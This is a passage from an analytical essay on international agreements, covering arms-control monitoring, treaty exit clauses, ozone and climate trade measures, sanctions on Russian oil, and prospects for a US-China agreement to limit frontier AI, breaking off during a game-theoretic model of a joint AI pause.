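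In their model, one state could arm in secret and a rival monitors it. Suppose a year of secret work costs the first state 1 and has a 1 in 10 chance of producing a weapon worth 40 to it. If we ignore the discounting of later years, trying it is worth 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. Under the deal the state also receives a reward worth 10, which the rival will withdraw on discovering the work. The rival finds out if the weapon appears, or if the work fails but monitoring detects it. If the chance of detection is p, the state keeps the deal when

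10 × (0.1 + 0.9p) ≥ 3.

So p must be at least 22 per cent. If the work were twice as likely to succeed, trying it would be worth 7 and p would have to be at least 62.5 per cent. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

If a rival's spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough, no inspections are needed. Otherwise the state has to allow inspections, but it can safely reveal only so much. Beyond that limit, the rival would rather use what it has learned to attack or outbuild the state than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the limit allows, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

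The trade-off depends on what a treaty limits. To check a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs, inspectors need to visit reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and few. To check a ban on turning existing material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases.

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use inspections to help overthrow him. Washington therefore never became convinced that the programmes had stopped, and it invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weakness. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side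 could monitor for itself.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, some of which might have happened without the trade-off. A government's stated fear of spies is also hard to trust, because a cheating government would claim the same. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it was not simply an honest state with secrets to protect. The argument is weakest at explaining the Soviet biological sites, where the secret was the weapons programme itself.

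### Notice to leave

When a treaty has no clause letting members leave by giving notice, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally allows a state to leave only if all the other parties consent, the members meant to allow exits, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit terms of earlier treaties. The table includes most of these treaties, along with the landmine ban.

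| Treaty | Notice | Reason required | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | None | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | Extraordinary events | North Korea (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Extraordinary events | Nobody |
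| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 6 months | Full explanation | Five European states |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | Extraordinary events | Nobody; expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year | None | United States, twice |

"Extraordinary events" must threaten the supreme interests of the country that wants to leave, but that country decides whether they do. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles.

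An exit clause makes a treaty easier to leave but also easier to join, since a government that can withdraw later risks less by signing. The notice period gives the other members time to respond before a withdrawal takes effect. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement limiting frontier AI, which would be shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements he cites.

The Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention with three months' notice. It stayed in because leaving would have revealed its secret biological weapons programme to the countries the weapons were aimed at.

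### North Korea's one remaining day

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, a bomb material, in a single operation, but the inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. When the agency demanded access to two more sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors.

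That deal broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty and that only one day of its old notice period remained. Many other members have never recognised the withdrawal, and the United States still treats North Korea as bound by the treaty and in breach of it. The dispute has had little practical effect, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

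North Korea's secret breach and open exit were two stages of the same conduct. Inspectors found the discrepancy within months, but North Korea could lawfully end the inspections by leaving the treaty. By the time it left, it already had the reactor and the fuel it needed. The three months' notice required for withdrawal helps the other members only if they can act within that time.

### Five exits from the landmine ban

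The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. According to ASIL, an association of international lawyers, 164 countries had ratified it by March 2025, but the United States, China, India and Israel had not. Russia has never joined either.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). The Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June (Human Rights Watch 2025, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*), and their exits took effect six months later. Finland's exit followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian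 disarmament treaty.

These countries feared Russia, a neighbour the treaty had never restrained, and mines became more valuable to them after it invaded Ukraine. They were not trying to free ride on other members' restraint. Finland now plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028 (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*).

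Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty the withdrawal of a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. Ukraine has instead declared the treaty "suspended". Canada, the UN and legal experts say that the treaty doesn't allow this, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The withdrawal clause was meant to hold members to the ban when they most wanted to use mines, but it left Ukraine with no lawful way out during the war, and Ukraine is now probably in breach.

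Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links that total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five exits can hardly have added to the total, since none took effect before 27 December.

### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2021 the two governments extended the treaty to 5 February 2026, the only extension its terms permitted. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, alleging American violations, but said it would respect the limits. The United States replied that the treaty contained no right to suspend it.

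In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did too. Donald Trump let the treaty expire and called for a new and better one. A few days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

Neither state broke the treaty by letting it expire, but the two largest nuclear arsenals are now under no treaty limit. Each side's restraint now depends on what it thinks the other is doing. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile, which inspectors used to check. Both countries have warheads in storage and missiles with room for more, so one could be well into a build-up before the other was sure of it.

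### How often states leave

*Hello, goodbye* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2019) counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945. It found that states were more likely to leave when their foreign-policy preferences had diverged from those of other members, and when other states had already left. It also found that nationalism at home was not the main driver.

Their data cover organisations, so they are weaker evidence about treaties like the landmine ban, but the Baltic states, Poland and Finland seem to fit the second pattern. If exits do spread, a government that values an agreement has more reason to stay, as in the models with far-sighted governments, but the agreement can also lose members faster once one state leaves.

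### Do states comply because treaties ask for little?

Abram and Antonia Chayes, who credited norms for states' good record of compliance, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually fail to comply because the wording is vague, they lack money or administrative control, or changing an economy takes time. On this view, the remedies are help, clearer rules and openness about what each member is doing, with little role for penalties.

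In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states have a good record of complying with treaties because the treaties demand little. They thought a treaty that demanded a large change would create a strong temptation to cheat and would need penalties to match.

The two secret breaches fit different explanations. The CFC-11 breach looks like the failure of control that the Chayeses describe, and it ended soon after outsiders made it public. The Soviet programme is what Downs and his colleagues would expect. The convention required little of the United States, which had already given up the weapons, but it required the Soviet Union to abandon a programme it valued, with no credible penalty for refusing.

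Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed the evidence on treaties more broadly in the journal PNAS in 2022. They searched 11 databases and found 24,096 records, including 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They could combine the results of 82 of these studies statistically, Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports.

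Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. The review found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In those five fields, treaties that could punish members, for example with financial sanctions or expulsion, tended to do better. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no detectable difference.

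These results favour Downs and his colleagues. States can comply with a treaty that has no effect, so shallow treaties would produce this mix of high compliance and weak results. The finding on transparency also counts against the Chayeses' remedies. But the review measured treaties' effects, not the reasons states failed to comply, so it can't rule out incapacity. Some treaties may also have seemed ineffective because there were too few good studies of them. And openness clearly mattered in the case of CFC-11, where the evidence came from scientists rather than from reporting required by a treaty.

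Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep, so their intentions could explain the effect attributed to penalties. Intentions could also explain the review's finding that treaties had larger effects around the time of signing than after ratification. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating a treaty changes what governments regard as normal, but it is at least as likely that governments sign when they have already decided to change course.

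## What has made it costly for states to stay outside?

Members of a treaty can restrict what they buy from and sell to a country outside it, or pay its government to change course. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals used both trade restrictions and payments, and every country eventually joined.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol set falling limits on how much CFC gas its members could make and use. It also barred them from trading these chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer trading partners for these goods, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

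Barrett modelled this kind of ban in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016), which lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) summarise. To illustrate with simple numbers, suppose 101 countries trade with one another. Giving up CFCs costs a country 2 after counting its own benefit, and losing a trading partner costs it 0.1. The ban ends trade between countries that join and countries that stay out, so every country loses its trading partners in the other group.

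| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 4 |
| 60 | 6 | 6 |
| 80 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 |

If the treaty has fewer than 60 members, each country does better outside and the treaty falls apart. Once membership passes 60, countries do better inside, so they all join and none loses any trade. If rich countries pay half the cost of giving up CFCs, the tipping point falls from 60 to 55. But if giving them up cost more than 10, the ban would fail even if every other country were in the treaty.

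India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol and planned to produce more CFCs. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra costs of developing countries, which already had ten more years than rich ones to make their cuts. India joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and the payments were available. Since both gave it a reason to join, we can't tell whether either would have been enough alone.

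The treaty also needed substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest American producer, no longer earned much from CFCs and had researched replacements that it could sell if governments restricted the old chemicals. Colgan, Green and Hale argue that domestic interests decide climate policy. If the same is true of ozone policy, the treaty succeeded because the chemical industry came to support it.

Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, remembers the events in a different order. He told Inside Climate News that companies opposed the treaty until governments signed it, and had shown few alternatives at an event he held just before the signing. Once they knew the limits were coming, he said, they found more substitutes than they had expected. There is some evidence for both accounts. DuPont accepted the idea of international limits in 1986, but it did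 not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after the signing and days after a major scientific report on ozone loss.

### What climate policy lacks

The Paris Agreement has no trade penalty for a country that stays out or does little. When India announced plans in 2015 to double its coal production, the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders", according to Barrett. He thinks other governments should have offered to pay the difference in cost between coal and a cleaner source of energy, and threatened a penalty if India refused.

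Governments have since tried the payments without the penalty. In 2021 the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU offered South Africa $8.5 billion, mostly in loans, to move away from coal. South Africa later postponed closing several coal plants because it was short of electricity. The United States withdrew in 2025, and a recipient has little reason to close a power station permanently when donors can leave so easily.

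Payments can also reward the wrong conduct. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in China and India earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when they make a refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas, and some factories appear to have produced more of it to be paid for destroying it.

A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would be much harder to apply to carbon. CFCs went into a fairly short list of products, such as refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol's members considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, and decided that this wasn't practical. Almost every traded good takes fossil fuel to make, so a carbon ban would have to restrict goods based on how they were made, which the members had judged impractical for CFCs.

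Substitutes for fossil fuels have improved greatly, and solar and wind power are often the cheapest new sources of electricity. But clean steel and cement still cost more than the ordinary kind. Barrett points out that chemical companies were well placed to make the replacements for CFCs, but oil companies may not have the same advantage in renewable energy.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Since a ban on trade would be so costly, Nordhaus proposed a small tariff. Members of his climate club would charge at least an agreed price for every tonne of carbon dioxide emitted at home and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

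A tariff based on the carbon in each import would miss most emissions, though it might seem fairer. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a carbon tariff would put almost no pressure on its coal-fired power plants. Nordhaus's tariff is meant to make countries join, and he justifies it by the damage from all of an outsider's emissions.

He tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Each region compares the cost of cutting its emissions with the climate damage it avoids at home and the effect on its trade. The table shows his results for the United States, in billions of dollars a year, when the carbon price is $25 a tonne and all other high-income countries have joined.

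| Tariff on outsiders | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The United States does better as a free rider unless the club's members put a tariff on imports from outsiders. With the tariff, it loses export income by staying out and gains by joining, because it can then tax imports from the remaining outsiders. In trade theory, a large importer benefits from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling to it. The club's members therefore gain by punishing outsiders, whereas the punishments in Barrett's repeated games hurt the countries that carry them out.

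Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent. In a few cases the group's membership never stabilised, so the table gives the average.

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff | Regions in the club, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | about 3 |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | about 4 |

If every region joined, a price of $25 would cut emissions by 18 per cent and a price of $100 by 72 per cent. So the club works well for modest cuts but poorly for the deep cuts governments say they want.

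The cost of cutting emissions rises much faster than the carbon price, while the tariff stays the same. In Nordhaus's formulas, quadrupling the price quadruples the cuts and raises their cost 16-fold. A country's benefit from its own cuts also rises 16-fold, because he assumes that each tonne does four times the damage. For the United States, the net loss from joining without a tariff would therefore grow from $8.2 billion to about $131 billion, while a 4 per cent tariff makes a difference of only about $52 billion to its trade. Once some countries stay out, the tariff also covers less of the world's trade, which gives others less reason to join.

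Cheaper clean energy could change this result, because it lets a club make the same emissions cut at a lower carbon price. The model's cost figures date from around 2011.

### Retaliation, trade law and poorer exporters

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. In his example, about 70 per cent of the trade advantage that the United States gets from joining comes from taxing outsiders, who could cancel that gain with tariffs of their own. If they cancelled all of it, the United States would still do better by joining, but by only $7.4 billion a year, and harsher retaliation would keep it out.

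Governments may also doubt that the members will carry out their threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may be neither credible nor legitimate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that linking trade to a global public good creates a coordination game at best, so a club can fail simply because governments expect it to be small.

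Trade law is another obstacle. Members of the World Trade Organization have promised not to exceed agreed tariff rates or discriminate against one another. Nordhaus accepts that his tariff would conflict with these rules and proposes amending them to allow it and forbid retaliation. He also warns that a club could damage the open trading system. That was a stronger objection in 2015 than it is now. In 2025 the United States put tariffs of at least 10 per cent on goods from almost every country, several times what a club with a $25 carbon price would need. But a country that already faces high tariffs for other reasons has less to gain from joining to avoid the club's tariff.

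Poorer countries object that they would pay for a problem they did little to cause. South Africa and Eurasia, whose economies use a lot of carbon, lose most often in Nordhaus's results. He would exempt countries below a certain income, but he rules out payments between members because they would restart bargaining over how to divide the gains. If three countries split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any new split can be overturned in the same way. The ozone fund avoided that problem by tying payments to the cost of complying, which left less to bargain over.

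No government has set up such a club. Choe (2025), in *International Climate Agreements*, gives several reasons for this besides the risk of trade disputes. Some countries price carbon while others subsidise clean energy, and nobody has found a measure of effort that both groups accept. The Climate Club that the G7 launched in 2022 has no penalties.

### Europe's charge on imported carbon

The European Union has adopted the kind of carbon tariff that Nordhaus thought too weak. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Since 2023, importers have had to report the emissions from making these goods, and the charge has applied since January 2026.

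The charge covers the difference between the EU carbon price and the carbon price the producer has already paid. In Choe's example, the EU price is $110 a tonne and the Chinese price is $10, so an importer owes $100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide. If making a tonne of steel emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the charge on it would be $200.

Under this design, exporters from a country with no carbon price pay either way, so their government can let the EU collect the money or charge its own companies the same price and keep the revenue. The incentive to price carbon applies only to goods sold to Europe, however, and companies can weaken it by sending their cleanest steel there and selling the rest elsewhere.

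Neder (2026) explains in *A guide to the EU CBAM* that the import charge was created to protect European industry as the EU phases out free emission permits. Until the phase-out ends in 2034, the EU reduces the charge to match the permits it still gives away, so a fairly clean foreign plant pays little for now.

Deutschlandfunk's *CBAM als Wendepunkt* (2026) reports that the EU's carbon border charge is moving governments around the world to act. Turkey is probably the best example. It sells about two-fifths of its exports to the EU, and in 2025 it passed a climate law that creates a carbon market, partly to prepare its exporters for the charge. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in the same year, but it had planned to widen the market long before the EU proposed the charge. The timing is consistent with EU influence on Chinese policy but doesn't prove it. Stronger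 evidence would be a country raising its carbon price only for the goods it sells to Europe.

India and South Africa have repeatedly complained that the EU imposed its carbon border charge without their agreement, according to *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), from the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report. Many exporters see it as one of a growing number of European rules that make it harder for late industrialisers to catch up. *Europe Is Embracing Green Protectionism* (2026), an opinion article, argues that rich countries are penalising the poorer ones they promised to support.

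Choe cites research on steel and aluminium plants that found little harm to low-income countries, because they export little of either. But a country that depends on a single smelter could suffer much more than the average, and the EU does not exempt the poorest countries. The EU could answer much of the objection by spending the revenue on cleaner production in the countries that pay.

Stronger countries can bargain over the EU's carbon border charge. In August 2025, the EU promised the United States more flexibility in how it applies the charge, as part of a wider trade deal. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

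### Penalties for buying Russian oil

Secondary sanctions put pressure on outsiders much faster than a carbon charge does. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled payments for Russia's arms industry. For most banks, Russian business is worth far less than access to the dollar. Banks in Turkey, the UAE and China began to delay or refuse payments within weeks, although their governments had not changed policy. Turkey's exports to Russia in the first quarter of 2024 were about a third lower than a year earlier.

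In August 2025 Donald Trump tried to change India's policy directly. He put an extra 25 per cent tariff on many Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, which brought the total on most of them to 50 per cent. The table shows India's imports of Russian crude, in millions of barrels a day. The 2026 figures come from FleetLeaks' *India cuts Russian oil imports as refiners diversify crude* (2026).

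| Month | Imports | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 1.8 | The tariff had been in force for three months |
| December 2025 | about 1.2 | American sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies had taken full effect |
| July 2026 | about 2.8 | The war with Iran had cut supplies from the Gulf |
| November 2026 | about 1.65 | Gulf oil was returning, and Congress had authorised new tariffs |

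India bought as much Russian oil three months into the tariff as before it. Its purchases fell only after the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, which exposed Indian refiners to penalties. Refiners probably made some of their November purchases to beat the deadline, so the drop looks steeper than it was. Even so, the threat to refiners seems to have reduced purchases more than the tariff on India did.

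The tariff may still have influenced the Indian government. Trump removed it in February 2026, saying that India had promised to stop buying Russian oil, though India did not publicly confirm this. Two weeks later, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had relied on does not authorize presidents to impose tariffs.

The United States wanted India to stop buying Russian oil only while the world could do without it, and the war with Iran reversed the American position. With Gulf oil stuck behind the Strait of Hormuz, the United States waived some of its sanctions on Russian oil, and India and China bought record amounts, according to Outlook India's *Iran War Oil Crisis Explained* (2026).

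On 18 September 2026 the White House announced that Trump had signed a new sanctions law (Raufoglu, *Trump Signs Russia-Iran Sanctions Bill, Putting New Pressure Tools At His Disposal*). It allows tariffs of up to 100 per cent on countries that buy Russian oil and gas, but the president decides whether to impose them (Kumar, *Trump Signs Russia-Iran Sanctions Act, Authorises Up To 100% Tariffs*, 2026). By mid-October Trump had deferred them. Hindustan Times reports in *Deferred 100% US tariffs offer only temporary relief to India* (2026) that refiners had begun cutting back while the bill was still in Congress.

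Later figures make it doubtful that the law had much effect. India's spending on Russian fossil fuels reached a record in October, which Daily Pioneer's *India’s Russian oil imports hit record 6.4B Euro* (2026) attributes to a sharp increase in crude imports. Purchases fell in November, but an analyst at Kpler, which tracks the cargoes, gave mainly commercial reasons: smaller Russian discounts, expensive freight and more oil from Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Those two countries together sold India about 0.6 million barrels a day more than in October. Reliance, a large private refiner, bought more Russian oil while the national total fell, which is hard to explain if fear of American penalties caused the drop.

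If India believed the threat, it would have good reason to give in. At early November's discount of about $2.25 a barrel, Russian oil saves India only about $1.4 billion a year, while Indian exports to the United States were worth about $87 billion in 2024. But giving up Russian oil would cost India more than the discount. India imports about 5 million barrels a day from all sources, so if the loss of Russian supply raised the world price by $5 a barrel, it would pay some $9 billion more a year. American drivers would pay more too, which makes the threat less credible.

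The 2025 tariff also cost Americans money. India's government estimated that the tariff affected exports worth about $48 billion a year. If trade had continued at that rate, importers would have paid about $5.4 billion in extra duty between August and February. This is an upper limit because trade fell, and most of the duty was a transfer from American companies to their own government. The loss to the American economy came from purchases that Americans gave up or made from more expensive suppliers.

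The diplomatic damage is harder to measure. Days after the tariff took effect, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, visited China for the first time in seven years. Relations between the two countries had been improving since 2024, so the tariff can't have been the only reason. China bought more Russian fuel than India but faced no similar tariff in 2025, probably because it could cut off the rare earth metals that American factories need. Indian officials complained that the United States was singling their country out. A penalty that spares the largest buyer does little to persuade other countries that they are upholding a common rule.

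### Standards that spread by themselves

Barrett (2016) argues that states generally struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements, but find it relatively easy to coordinate. He advises looking for agreements that countries will want to join because others have, and uses oil tankers as his example.

Tankers used to fill their empty oil tanks with seawater to stay stable on the return voyage, then pump the oily water into the sea before loading again. A 1954 treaty limited these discharges. But nobody could watch every ship on the open ocean, and the countries where owners registered their ships had little reason to prosecute them.

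In the 1970s governments agreed on a treaty with an equipment standard that required large new tankers to carry seawater in tanks that never held oil. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has these tanks, and countries in the treaty can turn away ships that don't.

Suppose a tanker earns 1 unit a year from trade with each of ten countries, and separate tanks cost its owner 3 units a year. If two countries require the tanks, the owner earns more by giving up those two markets, but once four require them, it is more profitable to fit the tanks. The next government then gives up very little by adopting the standard, because many ships calling at its ports already meet it. Countries that register ships have to follow, or owners will register elsewhere. Countries in the treaty now register almost all of the world's merchant tonnage.

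A single large market can start this process. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the United States passed a law requiring tankers using its ports to have double hulls. The International Maritime Organization adopted a similar rule for the world's fleet two years later. The stalled charge on shipping emissions would also have relied on ports' power to turn ships away.

Standards have drawbacks as a substitute for limits on pollution. Separate tanks cost more than operating the old ones carefully would have, and the requirement didn't cover ships already in service until further rules extended it to them. Governments can also choose a technology that turns out to be second best, which becomes harder to change as more countries adopt it. And enough countries still have to adopt a standard to reach the tipping point. If only two countries in the example had required separate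 tanks, they would have lost trade without making the oceans any cleaner.

The approach also depends on something crossing borders, such as traded goods or ships. A country that requires electric cars or clean ships changes what manufacturers make for everyone else. But the owner of a coal plant that sells power at home doesn't need access to foreign markets and loses nothing when other countries build wind farms.

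Barrett therefore recommends several narrow agreements alongside Paris, each for a particular gas or industry. He points to the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the ozone treaty to HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. From 2033, countries that have joined the amendment may not trade HFCs with countries that haven't. American chemical companies wanted the United States to join, and the Senate, which in 1997 had unanimously opposed a treaty like Kyoto, approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Barrett told Inside Climate News that he isn't convinced such agreements could keep warming within the Paris limits, but he thinks they have the best chance.

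## Would the United States and China keep a joint limit on advanced AI?

The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. By early December 2026 they had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to hold talks on the risks. Many people who build these systems want governments to do more, because they don't expect any company or country to slow down alone.

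### Calls from inside the industry

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

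The statement says that "intense competitive pressure" keeps every company and country from slowing down alone. A player in a prisoners' dilemma would reason the same way and would want an arrangement that also binds the others.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei went further in a September essay, ranking possible agreements between the United States and its rivals by difficulty. He thought the easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting rivals to test their models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that can improve themselves would be harder still. He argued that a country gives up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress. He compared this to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other.

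Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and other industry leaders also said that development should slow down. Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of access to its offices and computers that employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But neither promise requires a company to build less capable systems. Both companies were also planning to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI put off its sale while it worked on safety. A chief executive loses nothing by calling for rules that are never adopted. Letting evaluators in requires a company to give something up, so it is better evidence that the companies mean what they say.

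### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments agreed in 2023 to discuss AI and first met to do so in Geneva in May 2024, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News. That November, their leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI.

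On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American export controls on AI chips. At a summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the alert channel and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

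Both governments gain from early warning of a dangerous system, so taking part in the channel requires little sacrifice. A government might still hide an embarrassing incident. In mid-November, public statements included no details on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, compares the idea to the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963. A partial ban on nuclear tests followed within two months, but the first limits on long-range missiles came only in 1972.

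Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the result differ. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported Trump as saying they had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. The account from China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), mentions no joint rules, but it reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump had told the leaders gathered in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

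A rule about military decisions would restrict how armed forces use AI but not how capable AI becomes. It is unclear whether the planned dialogue between officials has taken place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described it in the Chinese magazine Caixin as due that month.

Competition has meanwhile intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

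### How AI differs from climate change

An AI agreement could work with far fewer members than a climate agreement. In Barrett's simplest models, only two or three countries stay in an agreement that demands a lot of them. That is too few to stabilise the climate, but it might be enough for AI as long as no third country can catch up with the United States and China.

However, cheating on an AI limit can hurt the countries that keep their word much more than cheating on a climate treaty does. A government that cheats on a climate treaty saves money, and its extra emissions hurt each of the others slightly. When one member of Barrett's ten-country agreement cheats, the payoff to each of the other nine falls from 50 to 41. A government that secretly built much more capable AI might gain lasting military and economic power over its rival. In a model by the economist Li Gan, discussed below,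 a country's payoff falls by about three-quarters, from 2.5 to 0.6, if its rival cheats and is never caught.

A year of secret progress could also decide which country leads in AI, whereas secret emissions over the same period would barely change the climate. Barrett assumes that every country can see what the others do, which is much less likely to hold for AI.

Governments also have less shared evidence about the danger of advanced AI than about climate change. Scientists can measure warming and compare it with their forecasts, but nobody has observed the kind of catastrophe that the signatories of the July statement fear, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. A government can therefore more easily doubt the risk, or claim to doubt it.

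Domestic politics are different too. Colgan, Green and Hale would expect the owners of AI companies to fight any limit that reduced the value of their assets, as coal and oil companies have done. Some of the industry's leaders are instead asking for limits, but they want their competitors limited as well, and investors and chipmakers may not share their view.

### A model of a joint pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks when two rival countries, one six months behind the other, would keep an agreement to pause research that makes AI more capable. Both continue safety research during the pause, and either could secretly continue the paused research.

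The table shows what a country gets from each combination of choices.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, so without monitoring both race and get 1.0 each.

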